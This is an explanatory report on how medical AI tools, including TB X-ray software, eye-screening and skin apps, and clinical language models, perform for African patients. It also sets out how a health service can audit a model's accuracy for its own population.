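Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, ran 12 commercial products on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa's 2017–2019 national survey, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The makers never saw the test images.

The two best products had an AUC of about 0.90, and the three worst were under 0.8. Local origin did not predict performance. Nexus, from a South African firm that uses a Google model, was one of the two best, and RADIFY, also South African, was among the worst. The table shows five of the better-known products.

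| Product | AUC | Threshold that finds about 90% of cases | Specificity at that threshold | Sensitivity at the middle of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.902 | 0.07 | 67.7% | 80.2% |
| Nexus | 0.897 | 0.48 | 67.1% | 89.1% |
| qXR | 0.878 | 0.18 | 62.3% | 80.6% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.865 | 0.23 | 62.7% | 86.0% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84 to 0.86 | 3 out of 100 | 55.7% | 64.0% |

Qin and colleagues modelled a population in which 20 in every 1,000 people have tuberculosis. At that rate, a programme using Lunit with a threshold of 0.07 would test about 335 of every 1,000 people screened and find 18 of the 20 cases. The closest RADIFY came to 90% sensitivity was 82.6%, and at that setting the programme would test about 680 people to find 16 or 17 cases. If a programme could test only a tenth of the people it screened, Lunit would find 75% of cases.

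The thresholds vary so much because each maker uses its own scale. If a country buys Lunit for one province and Nexus for another and sets both at 0.5, it will miss a fifth of cases in the first and about a tenth in the second.

A threshold can also stop working when the same product is used on different patients. In an earlier evaluation of the same version of CAD4TB, a threshold of 50 detected 90% of cases. In the South African survey, the same threshold detected 64%, and the team had to lower it to 3 to reach 90%. One likely reason is that the survey sought out patients. Of the people with confirmed tuberculosis, 57% reported no symptoms, so many probably had early disease and fainter shadows on the lung than patients who come to a clinic coughing. Qin and colleagues found that thresholds also differ between versions of one product, so a software update can change how many cases a clinic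 misses even if the settings stay the same.

### Old scars, age and HIV

Tuberculosis can leave permanent lung scars that mislead both software and human readers. Among South Africans without current tuberculosis, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged 13% of those who had never had the disease and 63% of those who had. Raising the threshold for former patients helps little, because qXR's scores poorly separate those who have tuberculosis again from those who don't. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. To find 90% of former patients' cases, qXR needed a threshold of 0.34, at which it wrongly flagged two-thirds of those without current disease.

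Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in InferRead, a Chinese product, in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*. They used 1,890 X-rays from a 2017–18 case-finding campaign. The AUC was 0.81 overall but 0.71 among people who had had tuberculosis before. At a threshold of 0.12, set to catch at least 90% of cases as the WHO asks, specificity was 39.2% overall and 18.9% among former patients. The software flagged 1,234 people, of whom 261 had tuberculosis. Testing only those people would save 656 sputum tests but miss 28 of the 289 people with tuberculosis, which is a modest return. Somwe and colleagues call the performance acceptable but want the maker to train the software further before Zambia uses it for screening.

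Results for older people are also weaker. In South Africa, every product except RADIFY was better at ranking people aged 15 to 34 than those aged 55 and over, perhaps because older people have more scars from past illness.

It is less clear whether the products work worse for people with HIV, which may change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. Most of the 12 products had lower AUCs among people with HIV, but chance could explain each gap. Only 65 of the South African cases had HIV, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. In Lusaka, the AUC was 0.77 for the 37% of participants who had HIV, and chance could explain that gap too. Earlier versions of CAD4TB did clearly worse in people with HIV, so its makers may have since narrowed the gap.

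### 52,835 people in Uganda

Both of those studies covered only people who had given sputum, mostly because they had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, came closer to mass screening. Their teams set up tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs around Kampala and X-rayed 52,835 people, with or without symptoms. They scored the X-rays with qXR and, for most of the study, asked everyone with a score of 0.1 or more to give sputum. Of 7,219 people with a valid sputum result, 382 tested positive.

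The other 83% of participants scored below 0.1 and had no sputum test, so nobody knows how many of them were ill. Sung and colleagues had to assume how many were, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

| Assumed tuberculosis among people scoring below 0.1 | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.92 | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.83 | 65.6% | 74.5% |

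A rough calculation reproduces the last column. About 43,886 people scored below 0.1. If 1 in 1,000 of them was ill, the threshold missed 44 cases and found 382, or 90% of all cases. If 3 in 1,000 were ill, it missed 132 and found 382, or 74%.

The AUC falls for the same reason. Sung and colleagues scattered the assumed cases at random among the low scorers, so each of them ranks above only about 42% of healthy people, which is half of the 84% who scored below 0.1. To give an overall AUC of 0.92, the cases that scored above 0.1 must rank above about 97.5% of healthy people. The overall figure is an average of the two:

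- with 10% of cases hidden among the low scorers, 0.90 × 0.975 + 0.10 × 0.42 = 0.92
- with 25.5% hidden, 0.745 × 0.975 + 0.255 × 0.42 = 0.83

The higher figure is more plausible, because a separate Ugandan study that tested everyone supports the rate of 1 in 1,000. The rate of 3 in 1,000 is the national one, so it includes people whose X-rays are plainly abnormal. Specificity is about 95% at a threshold of 0.5 and 84% at 0.1, and hardly changes with the assumed rate. The maker recommends a threshold of 0.5, which misses about one case in five even if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

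The 84% in Uganda and the 39.2% in Lusaka don't show that qXR is twice as good as InferRead, because most of the Ugandans had clear lungs, which any product can recognise, whereas 91.5% of the Zambians had symptoms. In earlier studies that included only people with sputum results, qXR's specificity ranged from under 50% to 62% when it found 90% of cases. Qin and colleagues warn that their sample, which left out people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray, probably made the products look better than they are. That is likely for sensitivity, but the Ugandan results suggest that the sample made specificity look worse than it is.

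### Thresholds by age and sex

Men in the Ugandan study were about four times as likely as women to test positive. People aged 40 and over were nearly three times as likely as younger people to have an abnormal score, but no more likely to have tuberculosis. A score of 0.6 is therefore more worrying in a young man than in an older woman. For each group, Sung and colleagues found the score at which about 2% of people would test positive:

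| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Women | 0.52 | 0.89 |

The team compared these thresholds with a single threshold of 0.65 that had the same specificity, 96.1%. Sensitivity was 76.9% with these thresholds and 75.0% with the single one. If 80 in every 10,000 people have tuberculosis, that means finding one or two more patients per 10,000 people screened, with the same number of unnecessary tests. The gain was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the team used lower thresholds or counted very faint positive results as negative. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, which tends to make thresholds look more accurate than they are.

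The new thresholds would miss more of the older women who are ill. For example, a woman of 60 with a score of 0.75 would get a sputum test under the single threshold but not under the new ones. A health service might accept this in order to find more patients overall.

### Patients whom one sputum test misses

All of these figures depend on the assumption that laboratory results are correct. Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, tested that assumption in 483 adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. They took up to three sputum samples from each person, using a salt-water mist to help produce them, and followed the participants for a median of 4.6 years.

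A rapid test on one ordinary sample, which is roughly what the Ugandan programme used, found only seven of the 23 people who had tuberculosis at the start. Among people who scored above the usual CAD thresholds but tested negative on that sample, more than 30% turned out to have tuberculosis on further samples or fell ill during follow-up. Many apparent false positives were therefore missed or future cases. The share would be lower among shoppers at a Kampala market than among people living with a patient.

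Three image-reading products had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91 for detecting existing tuberculosis, but only 0.60 to 0.65 for identifying the 38 people who developed it later. A high score with a negative test is a good reason to take another sample, but the software can't reliably predict which healthy people will fall ill.

### Eyes, pregnancy scans and skin

Other imported image models have had very different results. *Artificial intelligence using deep learning* (Bellemo, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested a Singaporean eye-screening model in Zambia. *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023) tested a Spanish model for pregnancy scans in five African countries. *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) tested First Derm's skin app,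 Skin Image Search, on photographs patients had sent to a Ugandan telehealth company.

| Task | Training images | African test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find eye damage from diabetes | 76,370 photographs of patients in Singapore | 1,574 people with diabetes in Zambia | AUC 0.973 |
| Recognise which part of the fetus a scan shows | Scans of 1,792 women in Barcelona | 25 women each in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda | AUC 0.98 in Algeria, lower and uneven elsewhere |
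| Name a skin condition | 63,237 phone photographs, an estimated 5–10% of black skin | 123 photographs from Uganda | Right answer among five suggestions for 17%, against 69.9% reported by the maker |

### The camera and the scanner

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. A model trained in Singapore and tested in Zambia detected disease that needs a specialist with a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 89.0%. It also detected 170 of the 171 eyes whose sight was in danger. These results suggest that the signs of the disease are much the same in both countries.

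The model is SELENA+, according to Nova Hub's *Population-Based Eye Screening Study Published in The Lancet*. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports a later comparison of SELENA+ with three other commercial systems on photographs of 689 people in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. SELENA+ had a sensitivity of 91.8%, almost the same as in Zambia, but a specificity of only 72.9%. Part of the drop may be because the Zambian figures are per eye, while the Tanzanian ones seem to be per person. If each healthy eye has an 11% chance of a false alarm, a person with two healthy eyes has a chance of about 21%, which would put the specificity near 79%. The other systems had sensitivities from 83.9% to 93.7% and specificities from 70.3% to 79.0%. When the researchers left out photographs that human graders could not read, every system's sensitivity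 rose to 91% or more.

Picture quality matters more when staff use cheaper cameras and do not widen the pupil with drops. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a smartphone camera with built-in AI at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. The AI caught 10 of the 11 people with disease that needed a specialist, too few cases for a firm estimate. Its specificity was 99.7%, but this was easy to reach because most participants did not have diabetes. Graders could not read images of either eye for 28 (35%) of the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes, compared with about 10% of the rest. The accuracy figures leave out those 28, and the team had already excluded 232 people, mostly with dense cataracts, whom the camera could not photograph properly.

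An Indian study shows how far accuracy can fall. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested an algorithm from the Singapore institute that helped to develop SELENA+. The algorithm was developed using photographs taken through dilated pupils. When field workers photographed people's eyes at home with a handheld camera and no dilating drops, it correctly identified only 63% of the eyes that needed a specialist.

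An accurate reading helps only if the patient then gets care. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Half got an AI result and counselling on the spot. The other half waited for a health worker at a hospital to read the pictures and phone them, often weeks later. Among those who needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the others. Because the AI group also got counselling in person, the trial can't show how much of the difference was due to the software.

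Equipment may also explain the uneven results for pregnancy scans. The hospitals in Spain, Denmark and Algeria all used scanners from the same General Electric range, and the Spanish model did well in all three countries. The hospitals in Malawi, Uganda and Ghana used other makes, and the one in Egypt had a General Electric machine that produced poorer images. Staff and stage of pregnancy also differed between countries, so the study can't show that the scanners caused the uneven results.

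Still, when Sendra-Balcells and colleagues retrained only the last four layers of the model on local scans, the AUC rose above 0.98 in all five countries. Using scans from more than four to six patients added little, so the model had probably already learned the anatomy and only needed to adjust to how the local images looked. These figures are rough because each country's test included about a dozen women. Recognising a fetal thigh bone also does not show that the model could detect an abnormality.

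### Skin tone and the diseases in the training set

Skin colour can't explain uneven results on X-rays or ultrasound scans, which don't record it, but it might in photographs of skin. All the Ugandan photographs showed very dark skin, and the app's training images had included little of it. But skin tone alone can't explain why the app reportedly recognised 80% of the dermatitis pictures and none of the fungal infections, which were the largest group. Dermatitis is common in Europe and fungal infection is much less common, so the app had probably been trained on many pictures of dermatitis and few of fungal infection.

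Kamulegeya and colleagues write that the app ranked the right diagnosis first for those 80%, or 16 pictures, but by their own count it did so for only 11 in the whole set. Three general practitioners decided the correct diagnoses from the photographs and patients' accounts, without laboratory tests, so some of the app's apparent errors may be the practitioners' mistakes. The maker's 69.9% came from its own collection of images, which is an easier test.

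The WHO's Skin NTDs app covers 13 neglected tropical diseases of the skin and 24 common conditions. Its photographs are closer to what African health workers see, and more than 90% of the pictures in its library show dark skin, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for skin-related neglected tropical diseases (skin NTDs)*. Carrion, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues (2025), in *OP44 Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Health Technology For Improved Access To Dermatological Care*, tested the app on 605 photographs from five Kenyan counties and compared its answers with those of three dermatologists. For diseases with more photographs in its training set, the app was right about 80% of the time. They give no accuracy figure for the other diseases, and *Harnessing artificial intelligence* repeats the 80% without that condition.

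The app's training pictures included both darker skin and more relevant diseases, so we can't tell from its better result which change mattered more. Its accuracy held up for the diseases it had seen most often, which suggests that the diseases mattered more. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one app on equal numbers of pictures of the same disease on light and dark skin, then test it on both.

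## Do medical language models serve African patients worse?

A risk score such as QRISK3 uses a postcode because its developers put one in the formula, and they could remove it. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, responds to whatever a doctor or patient types. If a note mentions that a woman cleans houses for a living or comes from Kisumu, those words can change the advice, even though nobody chose a weight for them and there is no single variable to remove.

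The evidence on African patients is mixed. The strongest commercial models lose a little accuracy in Swahili and Zulu, while many models that a clinic could run on its own computers lose a lot. In a randomised trial in Kenya, health workers with a language model wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better.

### Changing only the patient's income

Researchers can isolate the effect of a patient's background by changing only that background in otherwise identical cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes such an experiment by Omar and colleagues. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

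The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income patients with the same symptoms. They also more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got a mental health recommendation six to seven times as often as other patients. All nine models showed these patterns, which clinical guidelines did not justify.

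Because the symptoms were identical, this is strong evidence that a few words about income can change the advice. It is weaker evidence about who is worse off, because the poorer patients may have missed scans they needed or the richer ones may have been offered scans they didn't need.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models against a clearer standard, the diagnosis that experts preferred. Changing the patient's background significantly changed how high that diagnosis ranked in 11 cases (58%) for Qwen and Baichuan, and in five cases (26%) for Ernie. Income was among the main influences on Qwen. Disadvantaged patients did not always get worse answers. For a patient with a panic attack, Qwen put the experts' diagnosis in its top three in 98.3% of answers when the patient had little education, and in 30.8% when the patient was highly educated.

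The descriptions in these experiments suit American and Chinese patients. An African version would have to vary other details, such as whether the patient lives in an informal settlement, walked to the clinic or has cash to pay for a test.

### Questions from African medical schools

Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 questions in English for *AfriMed-QA* from 621 contributors in 16 countries. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, and 10,000 are questions the public might ask a local doctor. The team told the clinicians who wrote exam questions to use African sources and avoid American exam material.

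In 2024 they tested 30 models on the experts' multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, with 79%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78%. Both had scored higher on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, GPT-4o by 8.9 points and Claude by 5.6. Small models mostly scored between 40% and 60% on the African questions.

Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the models had learned mainly from Western medical data. They point out that rashes look different on dark skin and that cancer patients in Africa often seek care later. But the models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't. Trainees had written most of the questions with place names, so these questions may have been easier.

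The African questions may also be harder than the American ones, or more of them may be flawed. One published example describes a woman with HIV whose muscles are weak and wasting. The listed answer is polymyositis, and "myopathy" counts as wrong, although polymyositis is a type of myopathy. Researchers would have to give both sets of questions to the same doctors to tell a harder exam from a gap in the models' knowledge.

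The differences between specialties may matter more to patients. The models did better in fields such as rheumatology and kidney disease than in paediatrics, infectious diseases and obstetrics, which make up much of an African clinic's work.

Scores have risen since. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists ten AfriMed-QA scores from August 2025, the highest being 85.7%. On the American questions, the leading model scored 96.5% in April 2026, according to Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026). The 11-point difference is not a measured gap, because the dates and models differ. It suggests, though, that the African questions can still be used to distinguish good models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AfriMed-QA* page lists the set as not yet saturated.

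Members of the public also rated answers to the consumer questions without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written them. They preferred the models' answers, which were fuller, but did not judge whether the answers were correct.

### When the right answer is missing

An exam question normally includes the right answer among its options, so a good score doesn't show whether a model can recognise when it should not answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested this by deleting the correct option from half the questions they took from each set. They told the models to pick the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option on these altered questions, in tests between November 2025 and April 2026.

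| Model | American questions | African questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 68% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 82% |

The average was about 70% for both the African and the American questions. Instructing the models to abstain unless highly confident cut it to about 48% on both.

Unlike exam questions, patients rarely supply every relevant fact. A mother who says her child has had a fever for two days may not mention a recent trip to a malaria area unless somebody asks. Handler and colleagues gave language models 181 health questions that doctors had judged to need more information but not to be urgent. The models answered without asking for that information in 73% to 96% of cases, though the researchers had asked them for "a clear, direct" response, which probably raised those figures. The questions were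 not specific to Africa, but failing to ask could do more harm where no senior doctor is there to notice.

### Swahili and Zulu

Many African patients describe their illness in a language other than English. *HealMed* (2026) is a test of 1,000 medical questions in nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts checked each translation. The table shows the average fall in accuracy for 14 models on fixed-choice questions, and the share of written answers from ten models that scored below 3 out of 5.

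| Language | Fall in accuracy from English | Written answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | | 10.3% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 59.7% |

The averages combine models with very different results. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 79% and 84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which was 1.9 to 5.5 points below their scores in six languages with more digital text. If their scores didn't drop in Thai, the gap for Swahili and Zulu would be about 3 to 8 points. No other model averaged more than 60% across the three languages. Three models built for medicine lost 13.6 to 20.8 points, so a clinic can't assume that a medical model will perform better in Zulu.

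The written answers often had language problems. In Zulu, 64% had problems with medical terms and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. GPT-5.4 did as well in the three less-resourced languages as in the others, but GPT-5.5, a model from the same company, marked the answers.

The questions came from existing English datasets, so the results provide little information about local diseases. When experts corrected the machine translations, accuracy in Zulu changed by an average of 5.8 points, rising on some datasets and falling on others. Unchecked translations could therefore distort a study's results by as much as the gap being measured.

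Some tools search a library of health documents before answering, and this search also works less well in African languages. In *AfrIFact* (2026), the search model with the highest English score (0.629) averaged 0.424 across ten African languages and scored only 0.313 in Yoruba.

Clinics without a reliable internet connection may have to use a small model on a local computer. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (March 2026), such models answered 33% to 65% of medical questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set. Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers but had the lowest accuracy, so consistency is not evidence that a model's answers are correct.

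### Drugs and tests the clinic does not have

Medically correct advice can still be useless. Suppose a health worker asks a model about a man with a head injury, and the model recommends a CT scan. If the nearest scanner is 80 km away, the worker needs to know which signs justify the journey and what to watch for overnight. The model would get full marks without including this information on an exam question that lists "CT scan" as the right answer.

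Olatunji and colleagues list the availability of drugs and diagnostic equipment among the reasons medical answers differ between countries, but they did not measure how often models recommended something a clinic lacked. A fairer test might start from the questions health workers ask on the job. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 such questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

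Developers can also tell a model about the setting. In the Kenyan trial described below, the tool's instructions pointed it to Kenya's national treatment guidelines. The tool had the same instructions for every health worker who had access to it, so the trial can't show how much the instructions helped.

### The Penda Health clinics in Kenya

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often do the work of primary care doctors. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o as they type. A green signal means the model found no problem, yellow means it found a minor one, and red means it found a critical one. The officer decides how to respond.

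*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) studied about 40,000 visits and found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. Those judgments depended on the officers' notes, which the tool also made more complete, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping.

A randomised trial then followed the patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They phoned patients after three and 14 days, and counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed higher-level care or suffered harm, such as a missed diagnosis.

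| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 | 14 |
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children assessed for it | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) |

Chance could explain every difference in the table. Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with it. This reversal is possible because patients in the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the other group.

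In an invented example, treatment fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 4% at another, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. If three-quarters of the tool's patients attend the worse clinic and three-quarters of the other patients attend the better one, treatment will fail for 2.6% of the tool's patients and 1.75% of the others.

In the trial, the tool's plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, which could have affected the result because each group had only about 100 failures.

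The tool did improve the records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. But the tool made no clear difference to antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure, so the evidence for better decisions comes mainly from what officers wrote.

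The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72%, which suggests the tool could have helped more if officers had handled its warnings better. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without it she would have sent home a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed.

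Clinicians can also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of African primary care, found that the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 visits (8.0%), but that clinicians took up harmful and helpful advice at different rates.

The model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, though that figure excludes computers, software and support. At that price, a poor clinic may find it harder to get a reliable connection than to pay the fee.

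The trial took place in private urban clinics that already audited their officers' work. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more where care is worse, but they did not test it in rural or public clinics. They left out people they could not contact for follow-up, which probably excluded some of the poorest. They compared the tool's effect by patients' age, sex and time of visit, but not by income, so the trial can't show whether poorer patients benefited as much as richer ones.

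## How can a health service find out whether a model works for its own patients?

The Kenyan trial needed thousands of phone calls to test one tool. Few health services can do that for every model they consider, but most can carry out an audit. Before staff act on a model's predictions, an audit compares them with what happens to local patients. It shows how accurate the predictions are, for which patients, and whether using them would be better than testing everyone or no one, but only a trial can show whether patients end up healthier.

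As a running example, suppose a mostly rural district wants to use a diabetes score to choose which adults get a blood test. All figures for this district are invented.

### Step 1: write down the decision

For each use of a model, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose which error to compare between groups based on who reads the score, when they get it, what they do next and how much harm each kind of error does. If a hospital uses a readmission score to arrange nursing visits, a missed patient goes home without help, while a wrongly flagged one only takes up a nurse's time, so they give priority to the share of readmissions missed in each group. For alarms that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they compare missed cases at a fixed number of alarms, because staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them.

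The same reasoning sets the threshold. If the district's staff would test up to nine healthy people to find one with diabetes, they should test anyone with at least a one in ten chance of having it, so the threshold is 10%. If they would test up to 19, the threshold is 5%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the common practice of choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That method treats a missed illness and an unnecessary test as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

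People can reasonably disagree about the right threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for advanced surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. The district should ask its own nurses, doctors and patients what threshold they would choose, and record their answer before anyone sees the results.

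### Step 2: compare the label with need

*Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) describes a 1990s model meant to decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. Its label was death within 30 days. The model rated people with asthma and other lung diseases as less likely to die, so the hospital would have sent them home. The records were accurate; Fletcher and colleagues explain that these patients were used to breathing problems and sought care sooner. The label measured how patients fared after prompt care, but the hospital needed to know how dangerous the infection was. A lung specialist would probably have spotted the problem by looking at which inputs lowered the predicted risk.

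An auditor can do the same with any model whose inputs are visible, and ask a clinician to explain each input that shifts the score in an unexpected direction. If the inputs are hidden, the auditor can have a nurse examine some people from rich and poor households who have similar scores, and check whether the two groups are equally ill.

In the district, the score's developers used diabetes diagnoses in clinic records as their label. As in the two villages, those records leave out people with diabetes who never reach a clinic. The audit therefore needs its own label, the result of a blood test given to everyone in the sample.

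### Step 3: collect local data, including people the clinics miss

The district should draw its sample from village household lists, because a sample from the clinic register would contain only people who already reach care. Survey teams record the model's inputs, take blood from everyone, whatever their score, and ask about household possessions, travel time to the clinic and HIV status. They need to return in the evening or at weekends to reach people who are out at work, who may differ from those at home. They also need to protect HIV records with particular care, because a leaked list could do more harm than a faulty diabetes score.

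A widely used rule asks for at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes. They recommended a minimum of 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. But that is the number for the whole sample. If the district finds 100 cases and splits them into five wealth groups, each group has about 20. Suppose the model flags 16 of the 20 in one group, a sensitivity of 80%. The margin of error is

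1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) = 0.175

or 17.5 percentage points either way, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. The table applies formulas given by Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, to groups in which 10% of people have diabetes.

| Cases in the group | People tested | Range for a measured sensitivity of 80% | Range for a measured C-statistic of 0.75 | Range for a measured E/O ratio of 1 |
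|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 62% to 98% | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.52 |
| 50 | 500 | 69% to 91% | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 1.30 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 72% to 88% | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
| 246 | 2,460 | 75% to 85% | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.89 to 1.13 |

With 20 cases in the poorest fifth, the model could look perfectly calibrated for that group while predicting only two-thirds of its true cases. Whittle and colleagues suggest a confidence interval no more than ten percentage points wide for measures such as sensitivity. That takes 246 cases per group, or 1,230 for five groups, and the district would have to test 12,300 people to find them.

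Comparing two groups is harder, because both figures are uncertain. If the model found 17 of 20 cases among the richest patients and 13 of 20 among the poorest, chance could still explain the 20-percentage-point gap. Roy and colleagues point out that a report of "no significant gap" looks the same whether the model works equally well for both groups or the groups were too small to reveal a gap. An audit should state the smallest gap it could have detected.

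### Newer ways to choose the sample size

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue against requiring a fixed number of cases to test a model, because the right number depends on the model and the patients. Their example is a score that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% do.

| Purpose | Patients needed |
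|---|---|
| Compare total predicted and observed cases | 423 |
| Check that high predictions are not too high and low ones not too low | 949 |
| Estimate the C-statistic | 347 |
| Estimate net benefit (explained in step 5) at a 30% threshold | 407 |

A study that has to do all four needs 949 patients, the largest of the four sample sizes, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The 100-case rule would give 233 patients. With 233, the observed rate at a given predicted risk would vary by 20 to 25 percentage points from one study to the next, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. With 949, it would vary by 5 to 15 points.

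Riley and colleagues' method requires estimates of the share of patients who will have the outcome, the model's C-statistic and the spread of its predictions. Free software then calculates how many patients the study needs. If a clinic's patients are more alike than expected, the study will need more of them. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a framework for setting a separate precision target for minority groups, or for calculating how precise a study of a fixed size is likely to be. Other recent work makes the C-statistic calculation easier. *powerROC* (2025) is an interactive web calculator, and *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) replaces a trial-and-error search with a direct formula that gives the same answers.

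Methods that set a target for each group are the most useful for a district worried about its poorest patients, because a sample size calculated for everyone together can include very few people from small groups. In an American kidney example in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, the minimum recommended sample of 511 people would include about 13 Asian and 18 Hispanic patients.

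The district can also measure sensitivity among its poorest people more precisely on the same budget by testing more of them. If it can afford 5,000 blood tests and divides them equally between five wealth groups, it will find about 100 cases in each, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points on sensitivity. If it takes half the sample from the poorest fifth and half from everyone else, it will find about 250 cases in each half, and the margin falls to five points. It can then no longer compare the middle groups, and has to give the poorest people less weight when it calculates district-wide results. Some groups will still be too small to assess well. If 10% of the 5,000 have HIV, the audit will include about 50 people with both HIV and diabetes, too few to detect anything but a large gap.

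### When only flagged people get a test

Many services audit a model they already use, and have test results mainly for the people it flagged. The cases it missed are then less likely to be found, so the model looks more sensitive than it is. If no unflagged person gets a test, the calculated sensitivity is 100%.

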